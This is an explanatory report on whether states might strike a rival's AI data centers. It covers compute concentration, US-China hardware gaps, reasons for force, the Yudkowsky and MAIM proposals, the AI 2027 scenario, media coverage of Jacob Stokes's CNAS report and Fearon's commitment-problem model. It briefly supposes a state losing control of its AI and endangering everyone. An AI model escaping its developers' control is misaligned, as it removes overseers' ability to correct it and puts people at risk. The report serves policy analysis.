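# Military Strikes on a Rival's AI Data Centers: Purposes, Feasibility and Escalation

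## What a frontier AI program consists of

A military strike on an AI data center is an attack with missiles, bombs or drones on a place where a company or government trains or runs artificial intelligence. Data centers in the Gulf, Russia and Ukraine came under attack in 2026. Strategists have also begun to ask whether one great power could halt or slow another's AI program this way, either after the rival has stolen an advanced model or before it builds one that far exceeds human abilities. They usually have the United States and China in mind.

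A frontier AI program builds models near the limit of what anyone can currently build. It consists of machinery, computer files and human knowledge. Bombs destroy machinery, but copies of the files may already exist elsewhere, and the knowledge stays with the people who have it.

### From chip to running model

The physical part begins with specialized chips, which carry out huge numbers of simple calculations at the same time. Nvidia, an American company, designs the leading ones, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them. Production requires lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. Very few firms can supply either. People in the industry call the resulting computing power "compute" and usually count it in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's hardware,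 defines one H100-equivalent as the peak performance of a single Nvidia H100, a chip that first shipped in 2022.

Data centers house chips and the equipment that powers, cools and connects them. Epoch AI counts neighboring buildings as one AI data center if they share an owner or operator and run hardware specialized for AI.

Training uses this hardware to produce a model. A model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights, that determine how it converts an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. At the start of training, the weights produce nonsense. The chips run an example through the model, measure how far the output is from the desired one, and adjust every weight slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this an immense number of times. In later rounds, the model attempts tasks, and the training process reinforces whatever led to success. A decade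 ago, a handful of chips was enough to train a leading model. A frontier training run now takes tens of thousands, according to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026).

Training produces a file containing the model's weights. Running the model to answer questions or carry out tasks is called inference, and anyone who has the file can do it anywhere with suitable chips. In the summer of 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, from a public website. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI tested the model on cloud servers with Nvidia chips, without sending any queries to Z.ai's own service.

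Z.ai had published those weights deliberately, which makes the model "open-weight". Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) explains that anyone may download, modify and deploy an open-weight model, even when its developer keeps the training data and the development process private. Someone with only the weights can therefore use the model, but developing it also took other files (the training code, the data and the records of past experiments) and the judgment of researchers who know which experiments failed and why. A program that lost its data centers but kept its weights and staff would still have the expertise to develop models, but would be short of machines to do it with.

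Training and inference have different hardware requirements, so a developer may use different chips for each. TechNode (2026) reported in September that the Chinese developer DeepSeek planned to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a site in Inner Mongolia for inference, with no current plan to train on them. One likely reason is the programming tools for Chinese chips, which Epoch AI describes as unstable and poorly documented. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training whenever they can get them.

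### Why so much compute sits in a few places

Developers place training chips close together because each chip handles a slice of the calculation and needs the output of others before the next step can begin. A slow connection leaves expensive hardware idle. Somala and Bye explain that Nvidia addresses this with a rack of 72 chips in which any chip can exchange data with any other at full speed. Huawei, whose chips are weaker, plans systems of 8,192 chips, with faster links between near neighbors than between distant ones. A company can run inference for its customers from many locations because one user's question does not depend on another's.

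AI data centers have therefore grown very large. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranked a site that Amazon runs for Anthropic first in November, with about 1,037 megawatts of power available for computing hardware. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which ranked first in September, was second with about 946 megawatts. San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. These are outside estimates, based largely on satellite images and public documents, and Epoch AI expects about four in five of them to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

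Power is only a rough guide to computing capacity, since some chips do far more computation per megawatt than others. Colossus 2 is still the largest site in the world by compute. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) puts its capacity at about 1.1 million H100-equivalents and its capital cost at roughly $36 billion. The leading sites of mid-2024 had about 100,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI calculates that the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

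A frontier AI program runs on several sites, some of them shared with other companies. Three companies use Colossus 2: SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding firm Cursor. Epoch AI's data lists Anthropic as a user of six sites. The 86 sites covered by Epoch AI's *AI data centers* hold an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI compute, so more than half is in places the group does not track. Capacity for the largest training runs is scarce and concentrated, but even those runs may not stay on single sites. Epoch AI projected that, if past growth continued, the largest run could use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents within two years of the forecast. That is more than twice what Colossus 2 has now, so developers would need either much bigger sites or a way to train across several at once.

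### How the United States and China compare

The gap in hardware is wide. Somala and Bye estimate that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make about 1.5 million of them in 2026 against Nvidia's 6 million, and that Huawei's best chip this year delivers about one-seventh of the performance of Nvidia's B300. Together, these shortfalls leave Huawei with roughly one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's output of compute. American export controls account for much of the gap. They keep the most advanced lithography machines out of China, so Huawei's manufacturing partner, SMIC, cannot pack circuits as densely as TSMC can. Memory also limits Huawei's output. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's entire domestic supply of high-bandwidth memory in 2028, its output would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

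Individual data centers show the same gap. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei's Horinger campus in Inner Mongolia, among the largest AI sites in China, has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, or 7 percent of Colossus 2. The uncertainty range is 36,000 to 141,000, or 3 to 13 percent of Colossus 2. A few Chinese sites match or exceed Horinger. *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that another campus in Inner Mongolia, which ByteDance may be using, has 1.5 times Horinger's computing power.

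| Site | Compute (H100-equivalents) | Power for computing | Estimated cost | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, United States | 1,112,000 | 946 MW | $35.8 billion | Nvidia |
| VNET Bayin Ulanqab, China | 123,000 | 221 MW | $8.4 billion | Huawei |
| Huawei Horinger, China | 81,000 | 170 MW | $6.4 billion | Huawei |

Figures in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) imply that a unit of compute at Horinger takes about two and a half times as much electricity and money as at Colossus 2. China is better placed to supply the electricity. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) compares the industry layer by layer and finds that China is ahead in energy, while the G7 countries and their partners dominate in chips and cloud computing.

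Many Chinese companies rent compute abroad as well as using domestic sites. According to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian trade report that relays figures from the *South China Morning Post*, this remote access amounts to about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026, or about twelve times Horinger's capacity, and could reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027. This complicates a strike because some of the rival's compute is in third countries and belongs to others.

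The two countries are much closer in the quality of their models. Goujon and colleagues call it parity, and Caixin Global (2026) reported that Stanford University's annual AI Index put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent. But on Epoch AI's capabilities index, in data that run to early 2026, every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average and never by less than four. CAISI judged the Chinese model GLM-5.2, from June 2026, to be about as capable as an OpenAI model from the previous December.

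The Chinese company Moonshot AI then released Kimi K3 in July, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) captured the reaction. British and American government testers were less impressed, at least with its hacking. For *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), they had it attack a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to fully compromise. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the strongest American models averaged 28.5. Hacking is one skill among many and the assessment was preliminary, but a model can evidently score near parity overall and still be far behind in an ability that armies and intelligence services care about.

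China trails by only months despite having much less hardware, partly because it rents foreign compute. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) adds that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. To the extent that this is right, the lag in models understates how far behind China would be if it had to rely only on its own machines and methods.

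### Why a lead might look like a matter of survival

A few months' lead in a commercial technology would not normally make anyone think of war. The argument for treating AI differently is that it might someday give one country power over all the others. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes this argument most fully. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organization; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; Alexandr Wang founded the AI data company Scale AI.

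Their argument starts with labor. If AI systems can do the work of skilled people, a country's output comes to depend on how good its systems are and how many chips it has to run them on. The same holds for weapons research. Superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks, would speed up every kind of military invention at once. Some of the results, such as much better drones or a cyberweapon that could disable a country's infrastructure, might leave nuclear deterrence intact. Others might weaken it, because deterrence rests on each side's confidence that enough of its nuclear weapons would survive an attack for it to strike back. Sensors that could track submarines through the open ocean, a method of locating every mobile missile launcher, or an effective missile defense would each reduce that confidence.

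The first state to build sufficiently advanced AI could impose its will on the others. Writers on the subject call this a decisive strategic advantage, and Hendrycks and colleagues call it a "strategic monopoly". The leading state might also lose control of the AI and endanger everyone, so a rival would see either outcome as bad.

None of this has happened, and experts differ on whether it will. In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, concludes that building artificial general intelligence (AGI) would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance. AGI is AI that matches people across a wide range of mental tasks, a lower bar than superintelligence. A country that had it would still need to turn it into wealth, weapons and influence, task by task and at a cost competitive with other methods, and in some cases this might not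 work at all. CNAS also doubts that China is racing toward AGI in the way Americans imagine. AGI is a rising priority for Beijing, but it is not the "North Star" that it is in Silicon Valley, and may never become one.

Both documents necessarily rely on analogy and conjecture, and CNAS describes its method as informed speculation. They differ mainly on how quickly an AI lead would produce a military advantage. If each model helps to build a better successor and new weapons follow within months, a rival seven months behind may never catch up. If useful weapons still require years of testing, factories and trained crews, a seven-month lag is only a minor disadvantage.

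Official worries are often more modest than either scenario. The foreword to the House committee's report expresses a fear of dependence rather than conquest. It likens Chinese AI models to the cheap Huawei and ZTE telecommunications equipment that spread through American networks and then took years and billions of dollars to remove. In May 2026 the American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Beijing and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks.

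CNAS warns that AGI may arrive gradually, with no single event for outsiders to observe. A government that saw a rival's lead as a threat to its existence and resolved to act before the decisive moment might therefore have no way of knowing whether that moment was years away or had already passed.

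## Reasons for a strike, and who has proposed one

A government might attack a rival's data centers because it fears the rival's growing lead. It might also have other reasons, such as punishing the theft of a model or enforcing a treaty. Each reason requires different evidence and implies a different measure of success, but public discussion often conflates them.

### Four reasons to use force

A retaliatory strike is a response to something the rival has already done, usually meant to punish the rival and discourage a repeat. For example, the United States bombed Libya in April 1986 after blaming the Libyan government for a bomb in a West Berlin nightclub popular with American soldiers.

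In a preemptive strike, a state attacks first because it believes its enemy is about to attack. Textbooks often cite Israel's destruction of much of the Egyptian air force in June 1967 as an example, although historians still disagree about whether Egypt was going to attack.

A state carries out a preventive strike because it fears what its rival will be able to do in a few years, not because an attack is imminent. It would rather act while the rival is still weak. Israel's bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 was preventive because Iraq had no bomb and the reactor had not started running.

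Treaty enforcement means using force to uphold a rule that a group of states has adopted. In April 2018 the United States, Britain and France struck Syrian sites that they linked to chemical weapons. Syria had been a party to the treaty banning those weapons since 2013. The strike was also partly retaliation for a reported gas attack a week earlier, and real cases often mix purposes in this way.

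| Reason | What the attacker has to show | How the rival could avoid the strike |
|---|---|---|
| Retaliation | The rival did it | Not doing it, or making amends |
| Preemption | An attack is about to happen | Standing down its forces |
| Prevention | The rival will become intolerably dangerous | Giving up the program, or accepting limits that others can check |
| Treaty enforcement | The rival broke a rule that applies to it | Obeying the rule |

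Prevention requires the rival to give up the most. A government can stop stealing models and still build its own. If it has to give up advanced AI while its enemy continues developing it, it may prefer to risk a war.

### A stolen model as a test case

Suppose American investigators discover that Chinese intelligence has stolen the weights of the best American AI model, and that a laboratory in China is now training the model further. The president asks for options, and one is to bomb the data center where the training is happening.

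Two hypothetical cases help to identify the reason for such a strike. If the president would still order it had the Chinese laboratory built an equally good model without stealing anything, the strike is preventive and the theft is mostly a pretext. If the president would order it even if the thieves had copied the weights and never used them, it is retaliation. Retaliation gives no particular reason to hit a data center, and the office that ran the theft would be a more natural target.

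The theft would probably matter in both ways. A successful theft could erase most of the American lead at once. It would also anger the public and give the president a justification for a strike. A theft can therefore trigger a preventive strike even if responding to the theft is not the strike's purpose.

Training a model is not an attack, even if the model is stolen, so a strike to stop the training would not be preemptive. A strike could be called preemptive if intelligence showed that China was about to use the model to shut down American power stations. The obvious target would then be the machines running the finished model, which may be in a different place from the ones training its successor.

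Some people would stretch the idea of an imminent attack to cover AGI itself. They argue that if a rival with AGI could overpower everyone else at will, the last moment for self-defense comes just before the rival finishes building it. But only the ability to attack would be imminent, and the rival may never use it. The argument also assumes that there is a recognizable point at which AGI is finished, and there may not be one.

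Writers already use these terms loosely. CNAS (2025) described one position in the AGI debate as "military preemption" to ensure that nobody can build the technology, which this report would call prevention. The difference matters politically because a government that says it struck first to stop an attack will get more sympathy than one that struck to hold back a competitor.

No treaty forbids countries from training a powerful model, so enforcement would not apply to the stolen model. If such a ban existed, the American company that built the model would have broken it first.

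### How states have answered theft and hacking

There is no publicly known case of a state using military force against another state solely because it stole information.

The nearest precedent for stolen weights is the Soviet theft of the atomic bomb's design. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the American wartime project, gave Soviet intelligence details of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, closely followed the American design. Britain imprisoned Fuchs, and the United States executed Julius and Ethel Rosenberg for conspiring to pass secrets to the Soviet Union, but neither country attacked it. A few prominent Americans did talk of war. In a speech in August 1950, Francis Matthews, the secretary of the navy, suggested that the country should be willing to start a war to secure peace, but the Truman administration disowned it. The case for preventive war in those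 years rested on Soviet power, and would have been the same if Soviet physicists had designed the bomb unaided.

The US government has responded to Chinese hacking with indictments, sanctions and diplomacy. In 2015 it revealed that hackers, whom officials linked to China, had taken background-check records on more than 21 million people from its personnel office. That September Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. The agreement did not cover the theft of the personnel records, because they were an ordinary target for spies.

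The Obama administration's 2011 cyberspace strategy reserved the United States' right to respond to hostile acts in cyberspace by all necessary means, including military ones. It did not specify whether copying a file, however valuable, would count as a hostile act.

States have used force against hackers in wars that were already under way. In August 2015 an American drone killed Junaid Hussain, a British hacker working for the Islamic State in Syria, where the United States was already carrying out airstrikes. Hussain had recently published the personal details of about 1,300 American military and government personnel and encouraged supporters to attack them. Ardit Ferizi, who had stolen the details, was in Malaysia, outside the war zone. Police there arrested him, and an American court sentenced him to 20 years in prison.

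Israel's strike of May 2019 is the most commonly cited military response to a cyberattack. During two days of fighting in which militants in Gaza fired hundreds of rockets, the Israeli military announced that it had stopped an attempted cyberattack by Hamas and then bombed the building where the hackers worked. It said little about what the hackers had been trying to do.

The Israeli strike is weak support for bombing a data center over stolen weights. The Israeli military was responding to an attempted attack that it said it had already defeated, and it was already bombing other targets in Gaza at the time. Hamas had no air force and no nuclear weapons. The strike showed that a government could bomb hackers and say so openly, but not that a great power would attack another over a theft in peacetime.

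Iran was also retaliating when it launched drones at Amazon's data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, three days after the United States and Israel began bombing it (The Intercept, 2026). The attacks were the first to deliberately target private data centers. Iran was not trying to stop Amazon or anyone else from developing a dangerous model.

### Bombing to enforce a ban

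The best-known proposal to bomb a data center appeared in *TIME* magazine in March 2023. It was written by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and has warned about AI for more than two decades. Yudkowsky believes that if anyone builds superhuman AI with anything like current methods, everyone will likely die, whether the builder is American or Chinese. His proposal therefore has little to do with which country is ahead, and nothing to do with theft.

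Yudkowsky therefore called for a worldwide moratorium. Governments would shut down the large computing clusters, cap the computing power that anyone could use to train a model, and lower the cap as training methods became more efficient. They would track every advanced chip sold and make no exception for their own militaries. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, the members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He accepted that this might mean a shooting war and argued that breaking the moratorium would be worse, even if enforcing it carried some risk of nuclear war.

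The striking states would be subject to the same limits as their target, so the proposal differs from a plan to protect one country's lead. The use of force would also be fairly predictable, because a government would know in advance what it had to avoid.

A country outside the agreement has broken no promise, so bombing it would be a preventive strike by a coalition, with the treaty defining what the coalition would not tolerate. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offers a discouraging comparison. India and Pakistan never joined it, and when they tested nuclear weapons in 1998, the United States and others imposed sanctions, but no one bombed them. Supporters of an AI halt would reply that the world can survive the danger of two more nuclear powers but might not survive a single superintelligence. The proposal depends on governments coming to believe this before they have proof.

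MIRI researchers have since tried to work out what a halt would involve. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) propose that states first build an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to monitor AI development and stop it if they decide to. The halt itself would come later and might last for decades. Barnett and Scher, who openly favor the halt, judge the risk of war to be low in this scenario and high in one where countries threaten to sabotage each other's projects. The low rating depends on a good deal of cooperation. If even one powerful country refused to join, the others would again face the choice Yudkowsky described, between tolerating a forbidden cluster and attacking it.

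### Sabotage as a threat

*Superintelligence Strategy*, in which Hendrycks and colleagues set out the fear of a "strategic monopoly", describes a different mechanism. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Any state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. If every state knows this, each should hold back.

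Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of escalating actions against a rival's AI project, starting with spying. The next step is covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers spoil a training run in ways the rival may not notice. Above that are open cyberattacks, and then physical attacks on data centers, which they call "likely unnecessary". The top step is a wider conflict, including threats against targets unrelated to AI.

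Every step on this ladder is preventive, though the hope is that the threat alone will be enough. The steps could be aimed at any country, including the United States. One of the paper's main aims is to argue against an American crash program to build superintelligence, which it says would give China every reason to sabotage American projects.

Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* summarizes the argument more bluntly, as a forecast that countries "will forcibly prevent" their rivals from racing to superintelligence, by cyberattack or even by strikes on computing and energy infrastructure. This is a fair account of where the argument leads, but it leaves out the doubt in the original about whether anyone would need to use bombs.

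That doubt holds only if the gentler methods work. If a rival could protect its training runs against spies and hackers, the only options left would be to attack them physically or accept them. Barnett and Scher identify a related weakness. Security at the leading projects would have to be strong enough to keep the technology from terrorists and criminals, yet weak enough for other governments to watch and interfere with the work. They think today's enormous training sites help, because so many chips are hard to hide, but that this could change.

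*AI 2027*, a detailed fictional forecast that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes a scenario in which the gentler methods fail. It is the best-known story to include both a theft of weights and strikes on data centers. In February 2027, China steals the weights of Agent-2, the best model of a fictional American company called OpenBrain. The US president responds by authorizing cyberattacks on DeepCent, the Chinese developer that has the stolen model. The attacks do little serious damage because China has moved much of its computing into a heavily protected zone. Both countries move forces around Taiwan.

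In the story, the theft leads to retaliation by cyberattack. Planning for physical strikes comes later, when American officials are worried about how powerful China's AI may become and the fear of losing the race makes them consider bombing. The story counts for little as evidence. *Deep Dive · AI & National Security*, a guide on a personal website, sensibly lists both the stolen weights and the strikes under "vivid fiction to make a point". Still, this sequence seems more plausible than one in which a government bombs another great power out of anger at a theft.

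### What Jacob Stokes proposed, and what the headlines made of it

In September 2026 news sites in several countries reported that Jacob Stokes, a former American official, wanted to bomb Chinese data centers. Stokes worked on national security in the Obama administration and is now deputy director of the Indo-Pacific Security Program at CNAS. The news sites were responding to *Superpowers and AGI*, the CNAS report that casts doubt on whether AGI would automatically bring geopolitical dominance.

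CNAS published the report on August 27. Its summary lists nine recommendations for American policymakers, including a diplomatic channel with China on AI, a better way to track progress toward AGI, and programs to soften AGI's effects on society. Another is a scenario exercise on when and how Washington might intervene against a Chinese effort to build AGI. In such an exercise, officials talk or play through an imagined crisis, and they could conclude that intervening would be a serious mistake. The summary never mentions strikes, and in a newsletter promoting the report, CNAS (2026) described it as a study of how AGI would affect competition between the two countries.

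Stokes was more explicit in the detailed discussion. The *South China Morning Post* reported that Stokes wanted the government to consider the feasibility of diplomatic, espionage, cyber and kinetic measures to keep China from reaching AGI first. The kinetic measures included strikes on the data centers used to train and run a Chinese AGI, possibly before it was finished. *Look who wants to start another war!*, by the blogger ludditus, quotes another passage from the newspaper in which Stokes says officials would have to weigh the risk of a general war.

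Stokes did not present bombing as a favored option. *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager* (Developpez.com) quotes the report as calling it the most dangerous choice and the one most likely to lead to war. Stokes was less worried about cyberattacks, writing that they "might not provoke large-scale retaliation" (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*).

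The scenario is also hypothetical. Stokes imagined a surprise Chinese breakthrough, perhaps through robotics, that left the United States behind or about to fall behind, but the United States currently leads. The argument is preventive and does not involve the theft of an American model.

The summary advises the United States to prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first. Stokes thinks China's alleged record of stealing American intellectual property would justify this "legally and normatively". The recommendation, which Chinese planners can also read, makes it harder for the United States to argue that stealing an American model justifies an airstrike, since the United States would be prepared to steal a Chinese one in an emergency.

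At an online event on September 3, Stokes went further than recommending an exercise and said that government agencies, including the Department of Defense and the National Security Agency, should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such measures. Stokes compared this to the way an earlier generation of policymakers learned how nuclear weapons worked and reasoned from the science to the policy. Preparing a standard of evidence is more concrete than playing through a scenario, though it could restrain a president who wanted to act on a rumor as easily as it could help justify acting.

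The story then hardened as it spread:

- On September 4, Wilkins's headline had Stokes saying that it was time to "consider" strikes, which is close to what the *South China Morning Post* had reported.
- An AI-generated entry of the same date in an incident monitor, the OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), turned the consideration into a proposal.
- By September 11, the headline of WinFuture's *Irrer Vorschlag* (2026), a German report whose title means "insane proposal", had Stokes saying that the United States should bomb China's AGI data centers.
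- The same day, Collins (2026), in *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, reduced it to an instruction.

Some of the distortion was in the text of the article rather than the headlines. Stokes's remark at the event about thinking through "the particulars" referred to the intelligence that agencies would need. Wilkins placed it directly after a line about bombing crossing a major threshold in relations between the two countries, which makes the particulars seem to be those of a bombing campaign.

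The idea in the headlines did come from Stokes, however. Stokes listed military strikes, including strikes before China had developed AGI, among the options that the US government should study, but did not recommend carrying them out. A reader in Beijing might still reasonably find this proposal alarming.

### Reactions

William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a Washington watchdog group, told the *South China Morning Post* that such strikes would be "the height of recklessness". He objected to the risk of war between nuclear powers and to attacking preventively, since the United States would be striking data centers because of how China "might or might not" use them one day.

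The Chinese news site Guancha made a similar complaint in *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026), which accused Stokes of using a technology that does not yet exist to justify attacking civilian infrastructure. The version on Chinesepress.com acknowledges that a think tank's report is not a US government decision, but says that airing the idea publicly poisons the atmosphere and that technological competition is no reason to declare war. WinFuture reported that Chinese state media had gone further and likened such attacks to terrorism.

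These views come from journalists and commentators. The coverage quotes no serving official of either government, so it offers no evidence that Washington has adopted the idea or that Beijing has formally responded to it.

Outsiders can't easily judge how far the idea has spread within governments. In the talk *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, Mark Beall, who used to work on AI policy at the Pentagon, described hearing "whispers" in war colleges and military journals, and "shouts" from Silicon Valley, about bombing data centers. Beall called such discussion irresponsible, but said that it was taking hold in capitals around the world and that the temptation to go to war might grow as governments came to see AGI as a source of permanent advantage.

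## Why a state might choose war before a rival grows stronger

A preventive strike on another great power's data centers could start a war that would leave both countries far worse off. A rational government would order one only if it expected peace to turn out even worse. It would have to believe that the rival was close to superintelligence, that the resulting lead would be decisive and lasting, and that a strike would help and have bearable consequences. The case for a strike fails if any of these beliefs is wrong.

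### The argument and the objections to it

Hendrycks and colleagues forecast that rivals will sabotage any bid for AI dominance. Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), examines this forecast as three claims. First, China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence, meaning that the Communist Party falls or China stops being a great power. Second, China will therefore attack American AI projects, by hacking or by force, and delay them by at least six months. Third, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Delaney makes China the attacker only for simplicity, and the same logic would apply to an American attack on China.

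China would need to know that the United States was close to a decisive lead. Delaney expects it to have a fair idea, because American companies probably can't keep Chinese spies out and even very rapid progress would take months or years. But the pace of progress would have to fall within a fairly narrow range. If it is too fast, China learns of the danger too late, and if it is too slow, China can keep up and the United States never gets a decisive lead. Spies can also report what a model does today without knowing how it will affect the balance of power. And many influential people in China doubt that large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, will lead to superintelligence at all.

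There is also no obvious threshold for attacking, because American developers could add chips and enlarge training runs a little at a time, and no single addition would seem worth a war. Delaney counters that a vague threat can still deter. Russia does not know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot down one of its aircraft, and it behaves more cautiously for that reason. This is a good argument that vague threats can restrain a rival, but it is less useful to a government that has to decide whether to attack this month or wait for better evidence.

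The belief that a lead in AI could be decisive rests largely on the fear that superintelligence could undermine nuclear deterrence. A 2025 commentary from LawAI, a research institute on AI and law, cites former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's prediction that superintelligent systems will find an enemy's nuclear weapons with sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones.

James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford University, thinks AI is unlikely to end the mutual vulnerability of nuclear powers, in an essay for *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection commissioned by RAND and Perry World House. An attacker would have to disable almost every weapon on the first attempt, with no realistic way to rehearse. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random, keep its control systems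 off any network or find other ways to deliver warheads. Delaney adds that even a mostly successful attack might leave the defender with dozens of warheads to launch in reply.

Superior AI might not bring easy victories in conventional war either. According to Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, competition forces armies to adapt in ways that limit what even a perfect intelligence could achieve on the battlefield.

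China would also have no reason to attack if it expected to catch up quickly, either by its own efforts or by stealing the weights of each new American model. Delaney doubts that stolen weights would be enough, because a country short of chips may be unable to compete even with identical models. Even with a decisive lead, the United States might leave China alone, because a confrontation it was sure to win could still harm it. Chinese leaders may not be reassured by this, since the United States has tried to overthrow hostile governments before.

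Compute is concentrated enough for an attack to do real damage, and governments will take great risks to survive. But an attack on American soil would invite fierce retaliation. Data centers also serve the wider economy and the armed forces, so Washington might see their destruction as an attack on the country. It might then continue its AI work underground or at many scattered sites. Delaney ranks the possible attacks from hacking up to nuclear strikes, and thinks the more violent ones are much less likely.

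Delaney puts the chance that China will expect to lose its power at about 70 percent. If it does, Delaney gives about a 60 percent chance that it effectively sabotages American AI, and if that happens, about a 60 percent chance that the United States retreats. The chance that all three happen is roughly 25 percent. The same estimates give a 17 percent chance that China sabotages American AI and the United States refuses to back down, which is the outcome most likely to end in war. These are personal judgments, and they cover hacking as well as bombing, so the implied chance of a missile strike must be lower.

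### Why a promise of restraint might not be enough

If China mainly fears what the United States would do with superintelligence, the United States could promise not to do it. Such a promise might fail, for reasons Fearon explained long before the AI race.

War destroys lives and wealth, so two governments that agree on each side's chance of winning should both prefer a settlement that reflects those odds. If one side has an 80 percent chance of winning, the other could hand over about 80 percent of what is at stake, and both would avoid the losses of fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asked why rational governments sometimes fight anyway. One reason is that they hide their real strength and resolve to get a better deal, and so misjudge each other. Another is the commitment problem, which arises when both sides would prefer a deal to war, but at least one would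 have an incentive to break it later and nobody could stop it.

A rising state would gladly promise to keep its future demands modest if that averted an attack today. But once it is stronger, it can demand more, and its weaker neighbor will have to give way. Both governments can foresee this, so the neighbor may start a preventive war while it still has a reasonable chance of winning.

In Fearon's account, the declining state fears "the peace it will have to accept" after its rival has grown stronger. This fear can lead to war even if neither state is mistaken or malicious, and even if the declining state does not expect its rival ever to attack it.

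Fearon's example is Germany in 1914, whose leaders were alarmed by the growth of Russia's army. Even without attacking Germany, a stronger Russia could have pushed harder in the Balkans, which would have threatened the stability of Germany's ally, Austria-Hungary. Germany could not have relied on a Russian promise to hold back, because Russia would have had every reason to break it once it was strong enough. Fearon does not think this fear alone caused the First World War. German leaders seem to have hoped that Russia would give way over Serbia, but fear of Russia's future strength made them much more willing to risk war.

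The speed of the change matters as well as its size. Powell (2006), another political scientist, argued that a large and rapid shift in power underlies several commitment problems that Fearon had treated separately. If power shifts slowly, the rising state can make concessions year after year, and no single year's loss is worth a war. A sudden shift leaves too little time for concessions to make up for what the declining state is about to lose.

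Superintelligence might produce both the fastest shift in power in history and the promises that are hardest to enforce. Delaney's *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay applying Fearon's ideas to AI, attributes the enforcement problem to the loss of outside pressure. A country that breaks a treaty today may lose trade and allies, but one with a decisive strategic advantage would no longer need to care. Delaney notes that a rival's superintelligence need not be unacceptable in itself. If its owner could guarantee to share the wealth and leave other countries alone, those countries would much prefer that to risking nuclear war.

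In Fearon's model, states can sometimes avoid such a war. A rising state can give away part of the source of its new strength, as European powers sometimes did when they let others take territory to balance their own gains. The declining state can also avoid the problem if it can convince its rival that it will fight later rather than accept worse terms. Nuclear weapons may help, because a country that will still be able to destroy its rival's cities in ten years has less reason to fight this year. If Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence will survive, the commitment problem he described becomes less dangerous for the countries most likely to build superintelligence.

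### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate how large the temptation to attack early could be. Two states contest a stake, such as influence over a region, and controlling all of it is worth 1 in each period. Both states care a little less about the future than the present, so they value each period at 0.9 times the one before. Controlling the whole stake forever is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

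The declining state would have a 50 percent chance of winning a war today, but only a 10 percent chance from the next period on, after its rival's AI breakthrough. The winner keeps the whole stake forever. War costs the declining state *c*.

Fighting today is worth 0.5 × 10 − *c*, or 5 − *c*.

To keep the peace, the rival can give up the entire stake for the current period, which is worth 1. It can't offer more, because nobody would believe its promises about later periods. From the next period on, it will offer only enough to make peace as good as war for the weaker state. War would then be worth 0.1 × 10 − *c*, or 1 − *c*. If *c* is more than 1, this is negative, so the rival will offer nothing and peace will be worth 1 in total.

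The state therefore does better by fighting if 5 − *c* is greater than 1, that is, if its losses from war are less than 4. (If *c* is below 1, the rival has to offer a small amount later on, but the state still does better by fighting.) It would be rational for the state to accept losing almost two-fifths of the total value in dispute, even though a binding promise of half the stake in every period would have given it 5 without any losses.

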